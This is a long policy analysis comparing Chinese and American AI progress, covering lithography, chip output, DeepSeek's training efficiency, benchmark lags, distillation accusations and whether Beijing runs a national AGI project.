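SMIC could print denser chips in a single layer if it had extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. These fire a laser at droplets of tin to produce light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, which mirrors direct onto the wafer. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and it can't sell them to China.

China has a prototype EUV lithography machine. A team finished it in early 2025, partly with components from older ASML systems, according to a Reuters report relayed by TrendForce (2025). The machine produces EUV light but had not made a working chip by December 2025. The government's target for working chips is 2028, though people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. Asia Times reports that the machine is in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen and that Huawei coordinates a network of companies and state institutes. TechRepublic's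 *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'* adds that the teams work in isolation and that middlemen buy second-hand parts.

These accounts all rely on the same Reuters report, so they don't confirm one another, but they agree that the mirrors are a major obstacle. ASML itself has only one supplier for them, Zeiss in Germany. If a Zeiss mirror were as big as the Earth, its largest bump would be the size of a toy car, according to heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*.

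Chinese companies have made public progress on the EUV light source. A start-up called Langdao Silex exhibited one in 2026 with a claimed output of 15 watts and expects to need another three to five years to commercialise it, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. The company did not switch it on at the exhibition. ASML's early production machines had 125 to 150 watts, still far too little for mass production, and Langdao seems to measure its light before the mirrors lose some of it. In November another start-up, EUVIC Optics, raised about $7 million for a source that uses a different kind of laser. The Russian report *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026) says that EUVIC's prototype can already help inspect chips and develop coatings, but that a production machine is a long way off.

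Progress on the older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines is more immediately useful. Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, reported in July that China had begun producing its own for limited commercial use. Killian (2026), in *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift*, sees this as the possible start of a second chip supply chain. SMIC already makes its advanced chips on imported DUV machines, so Chinese ones would help it keep expanding if the imports stopped, but they wouldn't make its chips any denser.

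### When could China pass the United States?

The forecasters who have looked at this most closely don't expect Huawei and SMIC to make up the shortfall before 2030. Epoch AI thinks Chinese EUV machines probably won't be ready for production until after that year. This fits the dates Reuters gives for a first working chip, since a running factory would come some time later. The AI Futures Project expects significant numbers of fully home-made chips in the early 2030s if Washington enforces its controls as loosely as it did in 2025. Strict controls that also covered tools and components could delay them until the late 2030s. In the slow version of Dean's 2032 story, China is ahead by 2034, although he has since pushed back his lithography dates.

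None of this would come in time for the race in AI 2027, which is over by 2028. The AI Futures Project concedes that China would be in a strong position if the decisive period came in the 2030s, partly because it has far more spare electricity.

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to roughly double its output of computing power each year until 2028. If that rate continued, Huawei would have to triple its own output every year to match Nvidia in 2034. Huawei's output grew by about 60% in 2026. Even in Epoch AI's optimistic case for Chinese memory, with production reaching 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of 2030, Huawei would make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100 chips that year, which means its output would double annually.

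China therefore probably needs American growth to slow as well, whether from a lack of electricity, a fall in investment or a war over Taiwan. If Nvidia's output levelled off in 2028 at nearly 100 million H100e a year, and Huawei reached the optimistic figure for 2030 and kept doubling, Huawei's output would overtake Nvidia's in 2033 or 2034. China would take longer to overtake the US in total compute, because American companies would still have the chips they had bought in the meantime.

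## How far behind are Chinese models, and how did they get there?

Huawei's chips are years behind Nvidia's, but the best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones. AI 2027 puts the lag at six months in mid-2026, and public tests from that time mostly put it between four and eight. Chinese developers stayed this close with perhaps a tenth of the compute. If they did it by copying, Washington can try to stop them, but it can't do much about good engineering. DeepSeek is the best case to start with because it has published its methods in detail.

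### How DeepSeek saved compute

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters, or weights, but uses only 37 billion of them (5.5%) on each token, which is a word or part of a word (DeepSeek, 2024). The model is built from many specialised parts called experts. It scores every expert for each token, sends the token to the few with the highest scores, and combines their outputs in proportion to those scores.

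Models like this tend to overuse a few experts, which leaves the chips that hold the others underused. The usual remedy is to penalise uneven use during training, but a heavy penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds a small adjustment to each expert's score when the model chooses where to send a token. After every training step, the software lowers the adjustment for overloaded experts and raises it for underloaded ones. The adjustment doesn't change how much each chosen expert contributes to the answer, so it harms the model's performance less than a penalty does.

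V3 also needs less memory for attention, the mechanism by which a model looks back at earlier text. A standard model stores two long lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token. V3 compresses the information in both into one much shorter list:

- It multiplies the token's internal representation, h, by a matrix to get a short vector, c = W₁h. It stores c and a small extra key that records the token's position.
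- When it needs the key and value again, it rebuilds them from c with two more matrices: key = W₂c and value = W₃c.

This takes some extra arithmetic but leaves much more room for long texts and for serving many users at once.

Two other savings came from how DeepSeek used its hardware. It did much of the training with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory of 16-bit ones and let the chips calculate up to twice as fast. It also arranged the work across its 2,048 Nvidia H800s so that the chips kept calculating while data travelled over the slow links between them.

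### What the $5.6 million paid for

The full training of V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip). DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, which puts the cost at $5.576 million. Nearly all of those hours, 2.664 million, went to the main stage of training, in which the model learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text. That stage would take 54 days on 2,048 chips.

The number of calculations is easy to estimate. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so:

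6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

Epoch AI's database lists the same figure, which is less than a sixth of its estimate for GPT-4. Dividing V3's total by the chip-hours it took gives about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip. That is around a third of an H800's maximum speed in 16-bit arithmetic and a sixth of its maximum in 8-bit. Both fractions are believable, so the final training run can be explained without assuming a secret stock of chips.

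But the $5.6 million covers only that run. DeepSeek says the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also assumes that the chips were rented, so it doesn't show what DeepSeek spent on buying chips or on salaries. At most AI developers, experiments use more compute than final training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A company might be able to repeat V3 for fairly close to $5.6 million by following the published recipe, but developing that recipe from scratch would cost much more.

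### R1 and V4

R1, released in January 2025, is V3 with additional training in reasoning. The model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the better attempts. DeepSeek later reported in *Nature* that this stage cost $294,000 on 512 H800s, not including the cost of V3. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations in all, and guesses that OpenAI's comparable o1 took ten times as many.

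V4 followed in April 2026. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, according to DeepSeek (2026). The same formula gives 9.7 × 10^24 operations, about three times as many as V3 but less than half the estimate for GPT-4. DeepSeek concentrated on reducing the computation and memory needed for long texts. With a context of a million tokens, V4-Pro does 27% as much calculation per token as the previous model, V3.2, and needs 10% as much memory for attention. It compresses the stored information for groups of tokens, and in some layers it then uses only the groups that seem relevant.

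It is less clear which chips DeepSeek now trains on. Even if the American claims about Blackwell chips are true, a final training run the size of V4-Pro's wouldn't require those chips. 10,000 H800s could complete it in about five weeks at the speed achieved in V3's training. Newer chips would probably help DeepSeek more with experiments and serving customers than with the final run.

### The lag in months

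Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Epoch AI's more recent figure is for open-weight models. The best of these in 2026 have been Chinese, though Meta and OpenAI have also released some. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, compared with three in its previous analysis, which covered January 2023 to October 2025.

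The "four months" is at the low end of what Epoch AI's own data support. The test behind it is lenient. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and it counts an open-weight model as having caught up if the model wins in at least 5% of the resamples. If the model's actual score has to be higher, the lag is six months. Epoch AI also found an average gap of 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI eight and a half months to achieve.

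Government testers have found similar or longer lags. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated in May 2026 that V4-Pro was about eight months behind. CAISI uses test results to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty, assuming that the chance of success depends only on the difference between the two. Each additional 400 points of ability multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4-Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of solving any given task.

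GLM-5.2, which Zhipu (now called Z.ai) released in June, did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates its overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. On cybersecurity, the assessment found that it matches Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 paper from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only cybersecurity. It puts GLM-5.2 four months behind the frontier on 70 short tasks and almost seven months behind on long simulated attacks. The gap in 2025 was six to ten months. V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but in one simulated attack on a company network it got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't the best American model even when it was released.

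| Source | Date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Since 2023 | Best Chinese model, ECI | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | January–May 2026 | Best open-weight model, ECI | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| DeepSeek | 2026 | V4-Pro on reasoning | 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | V4-Pro, five fields | 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months overall, 4 on cyber |
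| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on cyber | 4 to 7 months |

Estimates vary partly because people measure at different times. A Chinese model looks closest to the frontier on the day it comes out, and the lag then grows until the next release. Epoch AI's daily average includes that growth, while a comparison of release dates leaves it out. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compares release dates and gives one of the shortest estimates. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined score, GLM-5.2 had 51 points and matched a GPT-5.4 that was 3.4 months older, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already had 60.

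Later results suggest the gap persisted through the autumn. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from October 2026 that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on cybersecurity. In September, open-weight models were about seven months behind on a visual reasoning test that uses photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

It is hard to say whether China is catching up. *Two Loops* (2026), by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, says that the gap "narrowed dramatically in 2025". Zhipu's Tang Jie, who might be expected to talk up his industry, has said that it may be widening. AISI's estimates of the gap in cybersecurity fell between 2025 and mid-2026, but AISI warns against assuming that Chinese developers will also match the large jump that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

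Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, trailed the best American models in tests of cyber capabilities. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found that it completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 also tried to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. It never managed to run arbitrary code, which the best American models did in about 20 cases.

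But a model that is behind can still be very useful. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that produced most of Anthropic's growth. K3 also completed the whole 32-step attack in one of ten attempts.

### Why public scores understate the gap

DeepSeek's own test results make V4-Pro look about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old when CAISI tested it. CAISI's results make it look like GPT-5, which was eight months old. The difference comes mainly from the choice of tests:

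| Test | Questions public? | V4-Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | No | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | No | 44% | 60% | 78% |

A developer can tune its model to a public test, even without cheating, by keeping whatever changes raise the score. Test questions may also end up in the training data. And leading models now get nearly everything right on the older tests, so a better model can score only slightly higher.

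GLM-5.2 shows the same pattern. Zhipu rated its coding ability between Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's, but it scored 42% on PortBench, well below the older Opus 4.6. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private benchmarks more generally and finds that the public ones underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two.

Private tests may understate Chinese models' abilities, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run the models through outside hosting companies, which may run them badly. This can't explain CAISI's findings, because CAISI ran V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 on its own servers and first checked that it could reproduce scores the developers had published. CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China, but it chose its tests before it saw the results.

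Comparing only public models can also miss a good deal of the American lead. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected users, scored 57% on the browser test, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 21% for GLM-5.2. AI 2027 makes the same point about o1 and R1. Chinese companies have unreleased models too, so comparing each side's best internal model would remove some of this extra gap, but American companies have more reason to hold back a model that is dangerous or very expensive to run.

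The scenario's six months is therefore a good estimate of the lag between publicly released models in mid-2026. It is probably a little too short as an estimate of how far the best Chinese developer was behind the best model inside an American company, which is closer to the gap the plot depends on.

### Does efficiency make chips matter less?

After R1, many people concluded that export controls had failed, because DeepSeek had nearly matched OpenAI with far fewer chips. There is some support for this in Epoch AI's data. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored 148 on the ECI with an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 operations of training. GPT-5 had scored 150 less than six months earlier with about eleven times as many. xAI's Grok 4 may have used a hundred times as much compute as an Alibaba model from the same month, and it scored less than two points higher. (The figures for GPT-5 and Grok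 4 are speculative.)

The opposite reading is that efficiency multiplies whatever compute a company has. If a new method makes every chip twice as useful, a company with ten times as many chips still has ten times the effective compute. DeepSeek publishes its methods, so American developers can use them too. A few of these methods help China more, such as those that compensate for the H800's slow links, because companies with better chips need them less.

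A simple model shows how a large gap in compute can go with a small gap in time. Define effective compute as the amount of compute multiplied by how efficiently a company uses it. If the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of g each year and the follower has 1/R as much, the follower is log R ÷ log g years behind. Suppose g is 10, purely for illustration:

- A tenfold deficit puts the follower 12 months behind.
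- A seven-month lag corresponds to a deficit of a little under fourfold. A follower with a tenth of the compute would have to use it about 2.6 times as efficiently.
- Each further doubling of the deficit adds 3.6 months.

The lag changes slowly even when the chip gap changes a lot. Export controls could work as intended and still add only a few months to the lag, so a steady lag doesn't prove they have failed.

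In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax combined. Epoch AI asks how a follower with so much less compute could use it more efficiently. It could invent better methods, copy the leaders' ideas, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models.

Epoch AI doubts that poorer companies have an advantage in inventing new methods. A shortage of chips does encourage researchers to try risky ideas that save compute, and DeepSeek has had several good ones. But researchers need chips to find out whether an idea works at scale, and some of the most important methods help large training runs more than small ones. Richer companies can also pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

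Copying ideas is quick. Several companies built reasoning models within months of o1, sometimes with several times less compute. But ideas also flow from China to America. And a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still have to train a model, which might take three months. Epoch AI thinks distillation is the most promising of the three, and estimates that it might cut the compute needed several-fold, though probably not tenfold.

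This favours the second reading, except for distillation, which helps a company only if there is a better model to learn from and so makes a follower dependent on the leader. In AI 2027, OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself for months, during which a Chinese company could not distil them.

Efficiency has made Chinese models cheap to use. AISI calculated that a long simulated attack would cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Low prices would matter less to a developer racing to build superintelligence than to a hospital or a factory.

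### Distillation: what the accusations amount to

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models, and it repeated the accusation to Congress in February 2026. That same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The White House's accusations followed in April and July.

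DeepSeek has denied part of this. When *Nature* reviewed the R1 paper, the company told the referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that V3 had learned from web pages, some of which contained text written by other companies' AI. DeepSeek was responding to OpenAI's claims, several months before Anthropic made its own.

None of these accusations has been proved in public. Anthropic relied on its own account records, which outsiders can't check, and it competes with the companies it accused. But only Anthropic could have seen the traffic, and it would be odd for it to invent such specific numbers.

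Epoch AI estimates that, if the numbers are right, MiniMax could have got about 100 billion tokens from Claude, or roughly 7,700 per exchange. It also finds that about 4 billion tokens are enough to transfer much of R1's reasoning to another model, so MiniMax would have had plenty. If DeepSeek's exchanges were of similar length, it would have got about 1.2 billion tokens. That could be useful for a narrow purpose, such as grading answers, but it seems far too little to explain how DeepSeek built V4.

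Experiments with R1 also show the limits of distillation. DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen models on R1's outputs. On a mathematics competition test, R1 solved 80% of the problems, the Qwen model with 32 billion parameters solved 73%, and the one with 1.5 billion solved 29%. A company still needs a capable model of its own to start with. For that model to reason well in many different settings, it probably also needs large-scale training by trial and error, which takes a lot of compute.

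Kimi K3's weakness in cybersecurity may be another sign of these limits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as an explanation. This is plausible, since the public versions of American models have safeguards against this kind of cybersecurity work, and a company can't train on answers the models refuse to give. But writing exploits is also difficult, and GLM-5.2 was no better at it.

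### Trade secrets and stolen weights

In the best-documented case of AI espionage, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and the systems that link them into supercomputers, while secretly working with technology companies in China. Economic espionage means stealing trade secrets with the intent to benefit a foreign government, or knowing that the theft will, even if that government didn't order it. The verdict therefore doesn't show that Chinese intelligence was directing him.

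The files described how to build and operate large AI clusters. They weren't a model, so the case is better evidence for the routine thefts of technical secrets in AI 2027 than for the theft of the scenario's Agent-2 model.

There is no publicly known case of China stealing a leading American model's weights. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a company might not notice a theft or might report it only to the government. But the performance of Chinese models can be explained without such a theft. A company that had copied the best American weights in 2025 or 2026 should have been able to match the American models on private tests almost at once, as DeepCent does with Agent-2 in AI 2027, and the models Chinese companies have released don't come close to doing so.

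## Is China running one national project to build AGI?

In AI 2027, China tries to keep up by centralizing its AI work as well as by theft. From mid-2026, the state gathers the country's best AI researchers into one collective and sends over 80% of new chips to a single guarded site. In reality, as of late November 2026, the leading Chinese developers are still separate companies that compete for customers, money and chips. But the state is buying shares in them and pressing them to use Chinese chips, and several of them say their goal is AGI.

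### Looking for the merger

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in the first half of 2026, reports "no concerted move by the government to centralize compute", a step it describes as necessary for any serious state effort to build AGI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that they saw no sign of a Chinese equivalent of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb. Both pieces came out before the merger was due, so later events matter more.

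DeepSeek, which would be an obvious core for a national project, has been raising money like any other start-up. It raised about $7.4 billion in its first outside round in June 2026, according to Dina's *China’s AI funding surge mints a unicorn every 5 days* (2026), and another 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) in the autumn. Caijing's *梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026) adds that DeepSeek doubled its target partway through the second round, partly because Nvidia's best chips kept getting more expensive. A company that could draw on a national pool of chips would hardly need to raise more money for them. DeepSeek has also hired a securities firm to prepare for a possible stock-market listing, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek wrapping up $15 billion fundraising to fuel AI race* (2026).

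Other developers have their own AGI plans. Zhipu wants to spend the proceeds of a domestic listing on pursuing AGI, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US*. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said in June that he hoped to establish "a long-term AGI organisation" in China, as NDTV's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Yao Shunyu Joins Tencent to Lead China’s AGI Push* reports. His hope suggests that the state is not already running one.

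The companies also make money in different ways. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Wang Graylin notes that ByteDance keeps its Doubao model closed and sells to Chinese consumers, Zhipu earns over 60% of its revenue from systems installed on customers' premises, and MiniMax earns about 70% from developers abroad. Graylin, who spent 35 years in the technology business in China, describes the companies as fighting one another to survive. This competition keeps prices low, and the models that Chinese companies launched around the Lunar New Year of 2026 cost about a tenth as much to use as leading American ones.

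Their chip supplies are separate too. Beijing has set separate limits on each company's H200 purchases, ByteDance rents chips abroad, and Alibaba and Baidu design chips that compete with Huawei's for scarce memory. The nearest thing to a central site is a planned cluster of 100,000 domestic chips, which ChinaTechNews' *Top Tech News Today, September 9, 2026* (2026) mentions without details. If the chips were Huawei's 910Cs, the cluster would equal about 80,000 H100s at ChinaTalk's conversion rate. That is 4% of the compute China had at the end of 2025, whereas the guarded site in AI 2027 has 40% of China's compute by February 2027.

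### State money in the developers

State investors supplied 27% of DeepSeek's second funding round, up from 2% of the first, according to Caijing's account of The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. They included China Mobile, China Telecom and the insurer China Life. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) describes company records confirming that the two telecoms companies invested.

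The state's stakes are still small. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, held 81.65% of the company in June and 67.4% after the second round, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). If he neither bought nor sold shares in that round, the new investment bought 1 − 67.4/81.65, or about 17.5%, of DeepSeek. The state's 27% share of the round would then be just under 5% of the company.

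Liang's shares therefore give him control of the company, but Chinese officials can give orders without owning shares. In 2025 the authorities in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, were reportedly screening investors before they could meet the company's leaders, and had told headhunters not to approach its staff. Singer and Sheehan add that some employees had reportedly handed in their passports because they knew things that might count as state secrets. Officials had also told leading AI researchers at other companies to avoid travelling to the United States. These restrictions are the closest the state has come to AI 2027, in which the researchers end up living at the guarded site, but stopping people from leaving or leaking is very different from making them work together.

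The state is also becoming a more important funder of the whole industry. State-linked investors took part in fewer than 10 AI deals a year before 2018 and in more than 140 in 2025, according to JawaPos' *Tiongkok Perkuat Kendali Modal Negara atas DeepSeek dan Startup AI* (2026), which draws on *Fortune*. Since April 2026 the authorities have reportedly required strategic AI companies to get approval before accepting American investment.

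Much of this money comes from government guidance funds, which invest public capital in industries that Beijing favours. Over two decades these funds have raised 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) in commitments, according to Wang in *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. Nearly a quarter of the capital they invested up to 2023 went to AI-related companies. In January 2025, days after Washington tightened its chip controls, two ministries added a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion).

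The managers of these national funds usually let regional governments and private venture capitalists choose the companies, because they bring their own expertise and money. This spreads investment across many companies, and many of the investments fail. About 80,000 Chinese AI companies have closed or deregistered in the past two years. Wang compares the approach to Beijing's earlier support for solar panels and electric cars, where it also financed many competing companies.

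### Plans, provinces and chips

China's 2017 national AI plan set the goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Provinces and cities responded with their own strategies, research parks and subsidies, and competed with one another for companies and talent.

The AI Plus initiative has worked in a similar way. It aims to put AI into existing industries and public services. In 2025 Singer and Sheehan called it a "policy meme", a rallying cry that helps people across the system find money for projects that fit it. Liaoning, a province in the industrial north-east, responded by setting a target of a 100-billion-yuan AI industry by 2027. At a technology park outside Beijing, the city government gives companies free computing power worth tens of millions of dollars, according to Enikos' *Σι Τζινπίνγκ*, a Greek summary of a *New York Times* report.

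This produces a lot of duplication. Fu (2025), in *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*, quotes the Party secretary of Guangxi, a region that matters little to Chinese AI, as saying that Guangxi "cannot be absent" from the field. In July 2025 Xi Jinping complained publicly that provinces kept starting the same projects, and asked whether every province really ought to be developing AI, computing power and new energy vehicles. In AI 2027, by contrast, the General Secretary reorganizes a whole industry in about a year.

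Beijing has been more forceful about chips. Besides limiting purchases from Nvidia, it has pushed some leading developers to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release, according to Graylin. Khaleej Times' *DeepSeek to raise at least $12 billion in Tencent-backed funding* (2026) reports that DeepSeek is working with Huawei on programming tools for Huawei's Ascend chips. The chipmakers SMIC and CXMT invested in DeepSeek's second funding round. So Chinese AI is becoming more integrated, but mainly through ties between each developer and its suppliers.

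### Swings between control and growth

Singer and Sheehan argue that Chinese AI policy depends on how strong the leaders think their technology is and how well the economy is doing. When they feel behind, they favour growth, and when they feel strong, they reassert control. There have been four periods so far:

- From 2017 to early 2020 China was catching up, and the government offered money and few rules.
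- From 2020 to late 2022 Chinese companies led the world in facial recognition, and the economy recovered quickly from the first lockdowns. Regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and tightened their control over online content.
- After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, China looked behind and its economy was weak. The internet regulator's first draft of rules for generative AI demanded "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" in all training data and outputs, which was impossible. Scholars objected, Baidu and other companies lobbied, and the government softened the final version.
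- Since DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 the two factors have pointed in opposite directions, because the technology looks strong while the economy does not.

This history fits poorly with AI 2027, in which China's leadership takes over the AI industry because the country is behind. A few policy swings are not much evidence for a rule, and the control involved was mostly over online content and the power of large companies. Leaders who thought the regime's survival depended on AI might well act differently. But ChatGPT's release in 2022 is the best real example so far of an American lead taking Beijing by surprise, and Beijing responded with lighter regulation.

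### The argument that the race story came from the West

Even without a single project, China could be racing if its leaders were pushing several companies towards the same prize. Ó hÉigeartaigh argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that they are not, and that the story of a US–China race to superintelligence was largely made in the West. Transformer's article, which one of his co-authors wrote, traces how American companies have used it:

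- In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.
- In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones.
- In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a Californian bill on safety testing, would "let China take the lead on AI".
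- In 2025 OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the Trump administration's AI plan, and used the threat to argue for looser copyright rules, among other things.

The story has also spread to official bodies. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) made a US programme to build AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, its top recommendation to Congress. The Obsolete Newsletter called the evidence behind the recommendation "threadbare".

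None of this makes the story false, since people can profit from a warning that is true. Transformer allows that some of those who repeat it believe it. (It also discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, paid for some of the think tanks that shaped Biden's chip policy.)

China's AI Plus blueprint doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. In its March 2026 five-year plan, Beijing promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". In the *People's Daily*, the country's economic planning agency compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose AI", which sounds less like a single goal. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubt that AGI is close or that current methods are enough to reach it.

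The part of the case that rests on funding is out of date. Transformer contrasts the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu had raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft had put into OpenAI, but DeepSeek has since raised about $23 billion in two rounds. Chinese developers no longer look short of investors, though American companies still have far more compute.

### The evidence that China does want AGI

DeepSeek's stated purpose is to make AGI a reality, and its founder, Liang, repeated this aim to investors in May 2026 (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*). He owns two-thirds of the shares, which puts him in a good position to pursue it. Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI his company's primary objective (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*).

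The most detailed evidence about the state's role comes from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025), in *Wuhan's AI Development*, argue that the national government shares the goal of AGI and is testing an unusual route to it in the city of Wuhan. In 2021 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local development zone announced a platform for "autonomously controllable AGI". A second group, led by Peking University, set up an institute there in 2022 and built a "social simulator", a virtual society where officials can try out policies on what are meant to be millions of simulated people. The researchers also expect AI that learns from a real or simulated environment to become more general than a model trained on text. China's main science funding body includes work of this kind in its guide for AGI projects.

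The Chinese state does pay for AGI research, which the simplest version of Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument leaves out. But this research does not much resemble DeepCent. Zhu Songchun, the scientist behind the simulator, is sceptical of the large language models that the scenario's race depends on, and his slogan is "small data, big tasks". Wuhan's AI computing centre had 400 petaflops in September 2024. If that is a 16-bit figure, it is roughly the power of 400 H100s, and DeepSeek V3's main training stage would have taken about nine months there instead of 54 days. The city's centres together were due to reach 30,000 petaflops in 2025, about 2% of the national total that the government later gave. Hannas and colleagues would reply that the Wuhan approach is meant to need less computing power, so if it works, its progress won't be visible in chip counts.

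China may also be doing work that outsiders don't know about. Hannas and colleagues warn that the United States has no reliable system for tracking Chinese AI, and Graylin claims that neither government knew much about what DeepSeek was doing before January 2025. A project as large as the one in AI 2027 would be hard to hide, because it would take nearly all new chips and the best staff from companies that serve hundreds of millions of people. A small project would be much easier to hide, since the 10,000 H800s that could train a model like DeepSeek's V4-Pro are only about 0.5% of China's chip stock at the end of 2025.

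Chinese leaders talk about competing with America. In September 2026 a senior official called AI the main battleground of the rivalry, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026), and Xi has said that AI will decide whether China can compete globally. At the technology park outside Beijing, he urged officials and entrepreneurs to use the state's ability to concentrate resources on major undertakings. These statements could describe a national AGI project, but they fit a campaign for robots and domestically made chips equally well.

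### Doubters in China

Fu's survey of Chinese sceptics includes people with official positions. Sun Weimin, chief engineer of the internet regulator, has said large models are overhyped and still far from being real tools of production. Wu Xiaoying, an economist at Peking University, points out that heavy investment in AI has not yet made the whole economy more productive. A survey by the Chinese Academy of Sciences found that most experts had a negative view of developing large language models, but it came out in March 2023, before China had its own chatbot.

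Some of the complaints are about a lack of coordination. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said in 2023 that developing one foundation model after another was "a tremendous waste of social resources". Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has warned that provinces copying one another's AI projects could end up with overcapacity and bad debts. There would have been less of this duplication if Beijing had been running a single project. Beijing could one day act on these complaints by merging some of the developers, but it would be doing so to save money rather than to build AGI.

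### Would the first to reach AGI win everything?

A race makes sense only if coming first is worth a great deal. Many people in Washington believe that the first country with AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead big enough to dominate everyone else, perhaps for good. Graylin doubts this, arguing that AI has no finish line and that rivals copy quickly, as the Soviet Union did when it ended America's nuclear monopoly after four years. He also points out that the US military can take more than 12 months to certify a model for classified work. A lead of a few months might run out before the military could use the model, unless it was willing to launch a surprise attack with an untested system.

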